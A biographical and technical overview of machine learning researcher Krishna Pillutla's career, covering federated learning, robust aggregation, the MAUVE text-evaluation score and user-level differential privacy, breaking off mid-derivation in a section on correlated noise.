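# Krishna Pillutla: career and research

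## Education, posts and honors

Krishna Pillutla is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, in Chennai. He works mainly on privacy and robustness. Privacy means training a model on people's data without the model revealing that data. Robustness means that training still succeeds when some of the data or participating machines are faulty. He is also the first author of the paper that introduced MAUVE, a score for how close a collection of machine-written text is to a collection of human text.

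Pillutla received his PhD from the University of Washington in Seattle in 2022, worked at Google Research for about a year and a half, and joined IIT Madras in 2024. He is a member of its Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI and, according to IIT Madras' *Krishna Pillutla*, now focuses on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and other generative AI.

### Education

Pillutla studied computer science at IIT Bombay from 2010 to 2014 for a B.Tech., according to the CV on his website, whose latest entries date from 2024. He wrote his thesis under J. Saketha Nath on optimization methods for distributed machine learning, in which several computers train one model together. He continued with distributed learning for his master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University (2014–15). His thesis under Maria-Florina Balcan, *Data Driven Resource Allocation for Distributed Learning*, became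 a 2017 conference paper with Balcan, Alexander Smola and three others. Two other early papers, one on skewed distributions in large datasets and the other on how cells respond to cancer drugs, have little to do with his later work.

Pillutla did his doctorate at the University of Washington from 2016 to 2022, advised by Zaid Harchaoui and Sham Kakade. His thesis is titled *From Enormous Structured Models to On-device Federated Learning: Robustness, Heterogeneity and Optimization*. The "structured models" are for structured prediction, which means predicting an object with many linked parts, such as a tag for every word of a sentence, rather than a single label. "Heterogeneity" refers to differences between the data on different people's phones.

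Federated learning is training one model across many devices that keep their data and send only model updates to a server. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, describe a round of it. The server picks a random group of devices and sends each of them the current parameters, the numbers that define the model. Each device then trains briefly on its own data. It takes a few steps of stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that looks at a small sample of examples and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error on them. Device $k$ ends up with its own version of the parameters, $w_k$. The server combines the versions into a weighted average,

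$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k w_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k},$$

and the next round starts from $w_{\text{new}}$. In the experiments of Pillutla and colleagues, the weight $\alpha_k$ is proportional to the number of examples on the device. Suppose that two phones take part, one with 100 examples and one with 300, and that for some parameter the first arrives at 0.2 and the second at 0.6. The new value is (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400, or 0.5.

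Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google developed this basic version, called federated averaging. Even when the data stays on the phone, an update can reveal something about it, so federated systems often add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the average of the devices' updates but no individual update. This also makes it hard to spot a faulty device. The 2019 paper addresses this problem by replacing the average with an approximate geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to a set of points, and a few extreme points move it little.

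Harchaoui was Pillutla's closest collaborator in these years and continued to work with Pillutla afterwards. Harchaoui co-wrote eleven of the 21 peer-reviewed journal and conference papers in the CV, and Kakade co-wrote four. Vincent Roulet worked with Pillutla and the two advisers on structured prediction. Yassine Laguel and Jérôme Malick worked with Pillutla and Harchaoui on federated learning for devices whose data differ from the norm.

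MAUVE brought in new collaborators from language research. According to the university's computer science school (Allen School, 2022), the team included Yejin Choi, a professor at the school and senior research manager at the Allen Institute for AI, as well as the student Rowan Zellers, the postdoctoral researcher Sean Welleck and the recent graduate John Thickstun. Swabha Swayamdipta was the remaining co-author. Lang Liu, a doctoral candidate in statistics, and Sewoong Oh, a computer science professor, joined some of the team for a companion paper on the statistics of the MAUVE score.

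Toward the end of his doctorate, Pillutla also began mentoring younger graduate students, including Jillian Fisher and Ronak Mehta. Both later led papers that he and Harchaoui co-authored.

### Facebook and Google

Pillutla spent the summers of 2019 and 2021 as a research intern at Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta. The second internship probably led to a 2022 paper on federated learning in which each device shares only part of its model. His five co-authors, including Michael Rabbat and Lin Xiao, were Meta researchers.

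From September 2022 to February 2024 he was a visiting researcher, in effect a postdoc, at Google Research. He worked with the Federated Learning team in Mountain View, California, according to a second IIT Madras biography. He had been in contact with Google researchers since at least 2019. In that year's paper, he and his colleagues thank Zachary Garrett, Peter Kairouz, Brendan McMahan, Krzysztof Ostrowski and Keith Rush of Google for discussions and for help with putting the method into TensorFlow Federated, the company's open-source software for federated learning. All but Ostrowski later became his co-authors. In 2022 he also gave a talk under the title of his thesis at Google, Microsoft Research and Meta.

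At Google his research shifted from robustness to differential privacy, which he and his advisers had mentioned in their 2019 paper only as a separate line of work that could be combined with theirs. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but it doesn't limit what the finished model may reveal to its users. For example, a language model may memorize a phone number from one user's messages and reproduce it for a stranger. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much any one unit of data can affect the result of training.

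The definition compares two runs of the same training algorithm. Call the algorithm $M$. It must involve some randomness, usually noise that it adds on purpose during training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has one more unit of data. The algorithm is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs

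$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The number ε sets the bound, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Researchers usually set δ, a small extra allowance, well below one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

For example, let $S$ be the set of all trained models that would complete a certain sentence with a certain person's address. Suppose that δ = 0, ε = 1, and training without that person's data produces a model in $S$ with a probability of 1 percent. Since $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, training with the data produces such a model with a probability of at most about 2.7 percent. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so this probability is at least about 0.37 percent. Someone who sees the model therefore learns little about whether the person's data was used to train it.

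With ε = 32 the factor is about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup>. The inequality would still hold if adding the person's data turned an outcome with one chance in 80 trillion into a near certainty. The bound is a ceiling for the worst case, and the true effect of one person's data may be far smaller, so a model with ε = 32 does not necessarily leak its data. But at such a value the formula alone offers hardly any assurance.

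The strength of a differential privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one unit. In much of the research, the unit is a single training example, such as one message. In *About me*, Pillutla describes his time at Google as work on differential privacy "at the user-level", where the unit is everything one person contributed. If ε = 1 protects each message and someone has written 32 of them, removing each message can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 2.7. The guarantee for the person as a whole is then only ε = 32, which allows a factor of up to about 79 trillion.

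In his papers from this period, Pillutla worked with Zachary Charles, Nicole Mitchell, Garrett, Rush and McMahan on datasets and on training with user-level privacy. Christopher Choquette-Choo, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Thomas Steinke and Abhradeep Guha Thakurta worked with him on the mathematics of the noise, as did McMahan on one paper. Kairouz, McMahan, Sewoong Oh and Alina Oprea worked with him on checking privacy guarantees experimentally. He also mentored an intern, Nikhil Kandpal, who led a 2023 study of privacy attacks on language models.

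### IIT Madras

Pillutla has been an assistant professor since 2024. On that version of his homepage, whose newest item is from March 2024, he called himself an "incoming" assistant professor who would start in April. He is also a principal investigator at the institute's Centre for Responsible AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Krishna Pillutla*.

Thakurta is the clearest link between the Google years and the new group. He and Pillutla wrote a 2025 paper on generating text with differential privacy with Vishnu Vinod, a post-baccalaureate fellow whom Pillutla mentored. The fellowship is a full-time research position for recent graduates. The Centre's page about Pillutla at IIT Madras also lists a paper on deception by AI agents. Atharvan Dogra is its first author, and his co-authors include Balaraman Ravindran, a senior colleague of Pillutla's at the institute.

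In *Note to Prospective Students*, Pillutla writes that he is in academia mainly to mentor. He usually takes one or two post-baccalaureate fellows a year and expects anyone who joins to commit for at least a year. He teaches an elective on privacy in AI and an undergraduate core course. His funding comes from ANRF, India's counterpart to the US National Science Foundation, and from Schmidt Sciences, Google and his institute.

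### Honors

Pillutla's first award as a doctoral student was the Anne Dinning–Michael Wolf Endowed Regental Fellowship, a merit fellowship for the first year of the PhD (2016–17).

The J.P. Morgan PhD Fellowship followed for 2019–20, one of 14 awarded worldwide, according to Pillutla. Columbia University's *11 Graduate Students Selected for Prestigious Fellowships* calls the 2019 fellowship the inaugural one. It was part of a wider effort by the bank. Reuters' *JPMorgan awards research grants, deepening its AI push* (2019) reported that the first round of the bank's AI research awards consisted of 47 grants of undisclosed size to faculty and doctoral students. The bank wanted closer ties to universities and hoped that some students would consider working for it, although the fellowship did not oblige them to. J.P. Morgan says the awards are meant to support the next generation of AI researchers,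 so the fellowship recognized Pillutla's promise more than any particular result. JPMorgan Chase also funded part of the research on robust aggregation.

The MAUVE paper, which Pillutla wrote with six co-authors, won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. NeurIPS gave six such awards that year, from about 9,000 submissions. According to the Allen School, the criteria were "clarity, insight, creativity, and potential for lasting impact."

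In 2023, two papers Pillutla co-authored received honorable mentions in student paper competitions of the American Statistical Association. He had finished his doctorate the year before and mentored the students who were first authors. The Risk Analysis Section recognized Ronak Mehta's paper on training a model with extra weight on the examples where it does worst, instead of on its average error. That section's competition covers the theory and applications of risk analysis, and Mehta lists financial, environmental and health risks among its subjects in *Ronak Mehta CV*. The Section on Statistical Learning and Data Science gave the other mention to Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) for a study of influence diagnostics, methods for estimating how much a single training example affects a fitted model.

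Since he moved to IIT Madras, Pillutla's honors have mostly been grants for future work. Google Research's *Google India Research Awards recipients* lists an award to him for a project called "Improved Differentially Private Learning with Noise Cancellation". The year was probably 2024, because Angshuman Karmakar of IIT Kanpur is on the same list, and IIT Kanpur's *Prof. Angshuman Karmakar won the Google India Research Awards 2024* dates Karmakar's award, which came with a $20,000 grant, to that year.

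In 2025 Pillutla became an AI2050 Early Career Fellow. His project is about using AI in fields such as healthcare and finance with provable protection for sensitive data. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, runs the AI2050 program for researchers who work on hard problems in AI to benefit society by 2050. It chose 28 scholars in that round, who can together receive more than $18 million. Twenty-one of them are early career fellows with three years of funding, according to Princeton University's *Tri Dao and Ellen Zhong named AI2050 Fellows by Schmidt Sciences* (2025).

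He also holds the Narayanan Family Foundation Fellowship, which IIT Madras lists among his awards without a date. IIT Madras launched the fellowship with the US foundation of that name to attract early-career AI researchers, under the heading "AI for Social Good" (IIT Madras, 2021). It initially advertised a three-year, non-renewable term and a research grant of up to 3 million rupees (about $40,000 at the time), but these terms may have changed before Pillutla received the fellowship.

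## Doctoral research at the University of Washington, 2016–2022

Pillutla's doctoral work began with optimization for structured prediction and turned to federated learning in 2019. His 2021 work on MAUVE was largely unrelated to both topics.

### Structured prediction

In *A Smoother Way to Train Structured Prediction Models*, Pillutla, Roulet and colleagues (2019) describe a faster way to train models for structured prediction, which they first presented at NeurIPS in 2018. One test task was to find the names of people, organizations and places in a sentence by giving each word one of seven tags. A 20-word sentence has 7<sup>20</sup>, or about 80 quadrillion, possible taggings. The model scores each tagging and predicts the highest-scoring one. Because the score is a sum of terms for single words and for neighboring tags, the standard Viterbi algorithm can find the best tagging without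 trying them all.

Training also needs a measure of error. The number of wrong tags is the obvious choice, but it stays constant under most small changes to the parameters and then jumps, so it has no useful slope for an algorithm to follow. Researchers therefore often minimize the structural hinge loss instead:

$$f(w) = \max_y \{\phi(x, y; w) + \ell(y^*, y)\} - \phi(x, y^*; w).$$

Here $x$ is the sentence, $y^*$ is its correct tagging, $\phi$ is the score under the parameters $w$, and $\ell$ counts the wrong tags in $y$. The loss is zero only if the correct tagging outscores every other tagging by at least one point per wrong tag. Suppose the correct tagging scores 5 and the next-highest-scoring tagging, which has two wrong tags, scores 4. The model predicts correctly, but the loss is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 because the lead should have been two points.

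The loss involves a maximum over taggings, so a tiny change in the parameters can mean that a completely different tagging gives the maximum, and the slope of the loss then changes abruptly. The fastest gradient methods assume that the slope changes gradually. The stochastic subgradient method doesn't need this assumption and follows the slope for whichever tagging currently gives the maximum, but it converges slowly.

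Pillutla and colleagues smooth the maximum. The largest of the scores $z_1, \dots, z_m$ is also the largest weighted average of them, with all the weight on the top score. They subtract a penalty for putting too much weight in one place:

$$h_\mu(z) = \max_u \Big\{ \sum_i u_i z_i - \mu\, \omega(u) \Big\},$$

where the weights $u_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The number μ sets the amount of smoothing, and ω is the penalty. For scores of 2, 1.8 and 0 and μ = 0.5, a penalty based on the squared norm of the weights gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the second score rises to 2.2, they become 0.3, 0.7 and 0, whereas the plain maximum would move all its weight at once. A penalty based on entropy gives the original scores weights of about 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01.

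Entropy smoothing gives every possible output some weight, however small, so the sum must include all of them, even when there are 80 quadrillion. An efficient algorithm can compute this sum for a chain of tags, but for some other structures, such as alignments that pair up two sets of items, it is intractable. Squared-norm smoothing gives most outputs a weight of exactly zero, so a search for the top few can replace the full sum. The experiments used the top five for tagging and the top ten for images. This shortcut is exact only if μ is small enough compared with the gaps between the scores. Otherwise it is a heuristic without a guarantee.

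The resulting algorithm, Casimir, combines smoothing with Catalyst, an acceleration scheme that Harchaoui had co-developed. Catalyst solves a series of easier problems, each with a penalty for moving far from the last solution, and extrapolates from one to the next. Casimir-SVRG solves these problems with the stochastic variance-reduced gradient method, which occasionally computes the slope over the whole dataset to reduce the noise in steps based on single examples.

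The paper measures cost in oracle calls. One call is one search for the best output, or the best few, for one training example. To get within ε of the lowest possible loss on $n$ examples (this ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy), the two methods need, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\text{Casimir-SVRG: } n + \sqrt{\frac{n\tilde R^2}{\lambda\varepsilon}} \qquad\qquad \text{stochastic subgradient: } \frac{R^2}{\lambda\varepsilon}$$

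calls. The number λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, and $R$ and $\tilde R$ measure the size of the features, with $\tilde R$ at least as large as $R$. If the two are equal, $n$ is 20,000 and the subgradient bound is 2 million calls, the bound for Casimir-SVRG is 220,000. The advantage disappears when rough accuracy is enough. It also requires the user to choose ε in advance. A variant that reduces the smoothing as it goes has no such requirement, but its bound has no square root.

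The experiments tested the models on tagging, using about 20,000 sentences from CoNLL 2003, and on drawing a box around an object, using about 5,000 photos from PASCAL VOC 2007. The smoothed methods reduced the training loss faster than the competing methods on both datasets, but their predictions on new data were only about as good. For tagging, training loss was only weakly correlated with accuracy on new sentences.

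The comparison also leaves unclear how much time a user would save, because it counts oracle calls instead of time and omits the passes over the full dataset, which the authors considered easy to run in parallel. In principle, finding the five best taggings takes about five times as long as finding one, although the authors write that their optimized code made the difference negligible.

The paper cites concurrent, independent 2018 work on smoothing structured prediction by Mensch and Blondel and by Niculae and colleagues, which did not include comparable bounds on the computation needed for training. Pillutla and his co-authors also extended Casimir to neural networks by repeatedly replacing the network with a linear approximation. They returned to algorithms of this type in a 2023 workshop paper, *Modified Gauss-Newton Algorithms under Noise*.

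### Robust aggregation

Suppose five phones in a federated system send the values 1, 1.1, 0.9, 1 and 100 for some parameter. Their average is 20.8, although four of the five phones agree on roughly 1. The geometric median of single numbers is just the ordinary median, here 1. For whole models with parameters $w_k$ and weights $\alpha_k$, it is the point $z$ that minimizes

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \|z - w_k\|.$$

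Faulty models can't drag this point arbitrarily far as long as they have less than half of the total weight.

The server can't compute the geometric median directly, because secure aggregation shows it only averages. Pillutla and colleagues therefore approximate it with several averages in a row. The server sends its current guess $z$ to the phones, each phone divides its usual weight by its distance from $z$, and the server receives the average with the new weights:

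$$\beta_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\max(\nu, \|z - w_k\|)}, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_k \beta_k w_k}{\sum_k \beta_k}.$$

In the example, the faulty phone is four times as far from 20.8 as a typical phone, so it gets a quarter of a typical phone's weight, and the next guess is about 6.8. The second reweighting gives it about a sixteenth of a typical phone's weight, which lowers the guess to 2.5, and the third lowers the guess to 1.4.

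This is nearly Weiszfeld's classical algorithm. The tiny constant ν prevents division by zero when a guess lands on one of the models. Programmers already used this fix as a rule of thumb, and the paper justifies it as a way to smooth the kink in the distance function at zero, the same idea used in the work on structured prediction. Three averages per round were usually enough, so the method needs about three times as much communication as plain averaging, but it can run on existing secure aggregation systems.

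Pillutla and his coauthors tested the geometric median on two tasks. The first used EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with each of 1,000 simulated devices holding one person's handwriting. In the second, each of 628 devices held the lines of one Shakespeare character, and the model had to predict the next letter. The researchers corrupted the data on some devices by inverting the colors of the images or reversing the text. The geometric median then gave better accuracy than plain averaging for a linear model on EMNIST, but it made little difference for the neural networks on either task.

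The difference was much clearer when corrupted devices sent updates designed to flip the sign of the average. Plain averaging diverged in every such test except the one using the Shakespeare model with 1 percent corruption, where only about one round in twenty included a corrupted device. Training with the geometric median still converged. With little or no corruption, the two methods did equally well per round, so plain averaging was more efficient.

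The theory covers a narrower case than the experiments. The convergence proof applies to least-squares regression with the same data distribution on every device and fewer than half of the devices corrupted. It can also require many devices, about 700 per round in one example in the paper where a quarter of them are corrupted.

A more practical limit is that even corrupted devices must follow the aggregation protocol. A phone may send a terrible update, but it must report its correct weight. If it falsely reported being very close to the current guess, it would get an enormous weight, and the server would see only the resulting average. The paper excludes such false reports, which are part of the "Byzantine" setting, and notes that no method built only from secure averages can withstand them.

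Later critics have focused on devices that are honest but unusual. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024), in *FedSECA*, argue that methods of this type, including the geometric median, suppress useful information when users' data differ a lot. Attackers who know the honest updates can also hide among them and gradually push the model off course. They compared their own method with ten existing robust aggregators under seven attacks and found that the existing aggregators failed against at least some of the attacks. However, their setting has few participants, such as institutions, and a server that compares individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

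Pillutla also worked on unusual devices in papers on two other methods. Superquantile aggregation focuses training on the devices where the model does worst, and partial personalization keeps part of the model on the device. The journal version of the robust aggregation paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in 2022. According to Pillutla's CV, it was among the IEEE Signal Processing Society's 25 most downloaded papers the following year.

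### MAUVE

A program can score a machine translation by comparing it with a human one, but a story has no single correct continuation. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) instead compares a collection of machine-generated texts with a collection of human ones, and distinguishes two kinds of error. A model may write things that people rarely write, such as the same sentence over and over, or it may fail to produce some of the things that people do write. A model that always returned the same excellent essay would make only the second error.

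A language model, GPT-2 by default, first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects features of the text. A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings of both collections into clusters, 500 by default. Let $P$ be the shares of the human texts that fall into each cluster and $Q$ the shares of the machine texts.

A standard way to compare the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P|Q) = \sum_j P(j) \log \frac{P(j)}{Q(j)}$. But it is infinite if the machine never writes a text in a cluster where humans do. MAUVE avoids this by comparing both with a mixture, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$, for every λ between 0 and 1. Each λ gives one point on the divergence curve:

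$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P|R_\lambda)}\right).$$

The first coordinate falls as the first kind of error grows, and the second falls as the second kind grows. The constant $c$ is 5 by default. For example, if there are only two clusters, and the human texts are split 50 and 50 percent between them and the machine texts 90 and 10 percent, the even mixture is split 70 and 30 percent. The divergence from the mixture is about 0.116 for the machine texts and 0.087 for the human texts, which gives the point (0.56, 0.65).

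The MAUVE score is the area under the curve. If the distributions are identical, all divergences are zero, the curve reaches the corner (1, 1), and the score is 1. If they have no cluster in common, the points are $((1-\lambda)^c, \lambda^c)$, and for whole numbers $c$ the area is $(c!)^2/(2c)!$, which is 0.5 for $c = 1$ and 0.004 for $c = 5$. So the same pair of collections can get very different scores depending on $c$, although the authors found that the choice of $c$ didn't change how models ranked.

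Most of the experiments used GPT-2. The largest version had a MAUVE score of 0.02 when it always picked the most likely next word, which leads to endless repetition. Drawing words at random according to the model's probabilities scored 0.94 with nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least likely words, and 0.88 without it. Larger models scored higher, and longer texts scored lower, as they should, since GPT-2 tends to become less coherent as it writes more. Pillutla and his coauthors also wrote a program that produces gibberish with the same perplexity as human text, meaning that it is equally predictable to a language model. The gibberish got a nearly perfect score on a popular measure based on perplexity, but a MAUVE score of 0.06.

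In a human evaluation, 214 crowd workers rated pairs of texts from eight GPT-2 setups and from human authors. MAUVE's rank correlation with their ratings was 0.952 for how human-like the text was, 0.810 for how interesting it was and 0.857 for how sensible it was. With eight setups, 0.952 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighboring pairs. The agreement is close, but the sample is small and covers a single family of models. The paper won the NeurIPS award.

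Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell made the main criticism in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022), writing that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons". In theory, MAUVE measures a divergence between two distributions over texts, and the clusters are just a way to approximate it. They show that the approximation is poor because it ignores all differences between texts in the same cluster. Yet the score works because of the clusters. Older divergences matched human judgments about as well as MAUVE's, or better, when applied to the same clusters, and every divergence they tested did worse without them.

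They also examined what the clusters capture. Shuffling a text's sentences often moved it to another cluster, so the score is sensitive to coherence. Removing every "a" and "the" made little difference, so a developer could get a good score for text that no person would write. This may not matter much for models that reliably write grammatical sentences.

The original paper had already tested other embeddings and numbers of clusters. Scores based on RoBERTa, another language model, ranked the systems almost exactly as those based on GPT-2 did, and so did scores with 100 to 5,000 clusters. The tests show that the choice of embedding model and number of clusters hardly affects the ranking, but they don't explain why the method works.

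*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a longer paper published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023, examined each part of the method separately and supported much of the criticism. The choice of divergence, within a broad class, did not affect the ranking, but the embedding was crucial. Even simple word embeddings worked, while methods that compared strings of words directly missed known differences between models. The clusters were less essential than Pimentel and colleagues had suggested. Two ways of estimating the divergence from embeddings without clusters also agreed with human judgments, though they were slightly worse at finding the best settings for a model. Clustering remained the default.

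The journal paper also gives a more cautious account of how well MAUVE matches human judgments. MAUVE scores vary a little from run to run, and in the worst case the three correlations fall to 0.857, 0.714 and 0.762, only slightly above the perplexity measure's 0.810, 0.643 and 0.738. On images, MAUVE ranked models exactly as the widely used Fréchet distance did.

Other researchers now use MAUVE. Pillutla and colleagues mention its use in work on differentially private text generation, a subject he later took up. His CV lists about 5,000 downloads of the software a month, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, includes the score in its evaluation library.

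## Privacy research at Google, 2022–2024

Much of Pillutla's work at Google concerned user-level privacy. Pillutla explains why it matters for language models in *Towards user-level differential privacy at scale*, the slides of a talk from about 2025. A model does best at a task after training on data from that task. For a feature that helps people write email, that data is their own email.

### User inference

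Companies often fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on data from its intended use. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, showed that an outsider can sometimes find out whose data was used for fine-tuning. Knowing that a person's data was used can reveal something sensitive, for instance if everyone in the training data has a rare disease. The attacker needs only a few texts by that person, which don't have to be from the training data, and a way to look up the probability that the model assigns to a text.

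The attacker also needs a reference model, such as the same model before fine-tuning. For texts $x_1, \dots, x_m$ by one person, the score is

$$\hat T = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \log \frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)},$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the fine-tuned model and the reference model. If fine-tuning doubled the probability of every text, the score would be log 2, or about 0.69. Without the reference model, bland text full of common words would score high no matter who wrote it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the person's data was used.

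Lowering the threshold identifies more participants but also flags more outsiders. Kandpal and colleagues therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen participant scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect attack gives 100 percent.

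For a model with 125 million parameters, the AUROC was 88 percent on emails from the energy company Enron, 66 percent on news articles (with each website as a "user") and 56 percent on Reddit comments. The Enron dataset has 136 senders with a median of 279 emails each, while the Reddit dataset has 5,194 people with a median of 144 comments each. The results fit a bound the researchers derived, which suggests that the attack works best on people who contribute a large share of the data or write distinctively. Emails are distinctive because they contain names and signatures. Even one email gave the attacker an AUROC of 73 percent. On Reddit, inserting the same ten-token phrase (a token is a word or part of a word) into every comment by an artificial user raised the AUROC from 56 to 65 percent.

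Limiting each person's contribution can help. For artificial users in the news dataset, the AUROC fell from 77 percent when each had 100 articles to almost chance when each had five. But a company with few users would have too little data left if it discarded that much.

Example-level differential privacy gave only partial protection. On the Enron emails, it lowered the AUROC from 88.1 to 67.9 percent at ε = 32, and only to 64.7 percent at ε = 2. For someone with 279 emails, ε = 2 per email adds up to ε = 558 for the person, which provides practically no formal guarantee.

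Private training also made the model clearly worse. Its loss on new emails (lower is better) was 2.67 at ε = 32, compared with 2.43 without privacy. Ordinary training got below 2.67 after a third of one pass through the data. Privacy did not reduce the most confident identifications either. With a threshold that flags at most 1 percent of outsiders, the attack found 10.3 percent of participants at ε = 32 and 4.4 percent without privacy. There were so few senders that these percentages probably represent only seven and three people, respectively.

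### Correlated noise

The standard method for private training is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent with two changes. It clips each example's gradient, which means shortening it to a fixed maximum length if it is longer, and it adds random Gaussian noise $z_t$ at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_t + z_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model's parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ is the clipped gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. To protect users instead of examples, the algorithm computes one gradient from each person's data and clips it. Someone with 1,000 emails then can't move the model further in one step than someone with a single email.

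DP-SGD adds independent noise to the gradient at every step. The final parameters depend on the sum of the gradients, so they also contain the sum of the noise. Because independent noise cancels only by chance, this sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ steps. After 10,000 steps, it is typically 100 times as large as the noise from one step.

Correlated noise cancels on purpose. At each step the algorithm draws new noise and subtracts part of the old noise:

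$$\tilde z_t = z_t - \tfrac{1}{2} z_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{8} z_{t-2} - \tfrac{1}{16} z_{t-3} - \cdots$$

The coefficients come from the series $\sqrt{1-x} = 1 - \frac{x}{2} - \frac{x^2}{8} - \frac{x^3}{16} - \cdots$. Noise from two steps ago first entered in full, then lost a half and then an eighth, so 3/8 of it remains in the total. After step $t$, the accumulated noise is

$$z_t + \tfrac{1}{2} z_{t-1} + \tfrac{3}{8} z_{t-2} + \tfrac{5}{16} z_{t-3} + \cdots,$$

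which has the coefficients of $1/\sqrt{1-x}$. For noise that is $k$ steps old, the coefficient is about $1/\sqrt{\pi k}$. The variance of the total is the sum of the squared coefficients, and since the sum of $1/k$ up to $n$ grows like log n, so does the variance.

Because the noise partly cancels, later noise reveals something about earlier noise, and someone who saw all the noisy updates could partly undo it. To keep the same privacy, the algorithm has to scale up all the noise by the square root of that same sum of squares. With 10,000 steps the sum is about 4, so $z_t$ has to be twice as large as in DP-SGD. The accumulated noise is then twice as large as $z_t$, compared with 100 times for independent noise, so the overall error is about 4 instead of 100. In general, the error grows like log(n)/π instead of √n.

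Correlated noise is larger at individual steps than the noise in DP-SGD. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) gives a 40-step example using a closely related scheme. Correlated noise increased the average error of the individual gradients from 1.10 to 1.70 but reduced the error of their running total from 6.02 to 2.34.

Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay had already proposed these coefficients. Dvijotham, McMahan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Noise Generation for Streaming Differential Privacy* that the coefficients are the best possible if each may depend only on the age of the noise. Dropping this restriction would lower the error by at most 0.365.

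Generating the noise is slow because each step uses the noise vectors from all earlier steps, and each vector has as many entries as the model has parameters. Storing them for a million steps and 10 billion parameters would take about 40 petabytes. Old noise can be regenerated from its random seeds instead, but then the work per step keeps growing, and the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. An older method based on binary trees is fast, but for long runs its error is about 4.5 times the optimum.

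Dvijotham and colleagues replaced the coefficients with a sum of a few exponentials, a method they call buffered linear Toeplitz, or BLT. Suppose the coefficients shrank by a constant factor λ with each step of age. The amount to subtract would be

$$m_t = \alpha\,(z_{t-1} + \lambda z_{t-2} + \lambda^2 z_{t-3} + \cdots) = \alpha z_{t-1} + \lambda m_{t-1}.$$

If the coefficients shrank exponentially, the algorithm would only have to store one vector, called a buffer, and update it at each step. They shrink more slowly than any exponential, roughly like $k^{-3/2}$, but a sum of exponentials, each with its own buffer, can approximate them for the length of a training run. The exponentials that decay quickly match the first coefficients, and those that decay slowly match the later ones.

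The researchers used a result from approximation theory to prove that a small number of buffers is enough. The series for $d$ buffers is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most $d$, so the problem becomes how closely such a ratio can approximate $\sqrt{1-x}$. Work going back to a 1964 paper by Newman shows that the error shrinks exponentially with $\sqrt{d}$. A number of buffers proportional to $(\log n)^2$ is therefore enough to bring the noise as close to the optimum as desired. Leaving out all noise older than a certain age amounts to approximating with a single polynomial, which is much less accurate.

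With numerically optimized coefficients, five buffers are enough to bring the error within 1 percent of the optimal coefficients' error for 10 million steps. Each buffer is as large as the model, so five buffers take five times as much memory as the model's parameters. Coefficients optimized for a given number of steps can also perform badly if training runs much longer.

Google was already using correlated noise before Pillutla arrived. In February 2022, Google said a language model for its keyboard app was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a published differential privacy guarantee. As an example of the BLT method's practical impact, Pillutla cites a 2024 study in which McMahan, Xu and Zhang compared it with the previous production system for Google's Portuguese language model.

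### The proof for linear regression

Small accumulated noise doesn't guarantee a good model. In 2023 Koloskova and colleagues found two noise schemes with the same privacy and accumulated error, but training converged with only one. Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues therefore analyzed the error of the trained model itself in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

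Their proof treats training as a filter. In linear regression, each step changes the parameters by a linear function of the current parameters and the noise. The researchers can therefore split the noise into frequencies and calculate how much of each one ends up in the model. The simplest case is estimating the average of a set of numbers, where the error due to privacy noise is proportional to

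$$\int \frac{1}{S(\omega)}\,d\omega \;\times\; \int \frac{S(\omega)}{|1-\eta-e^{i\omega}|^2}\,d\omega.$$

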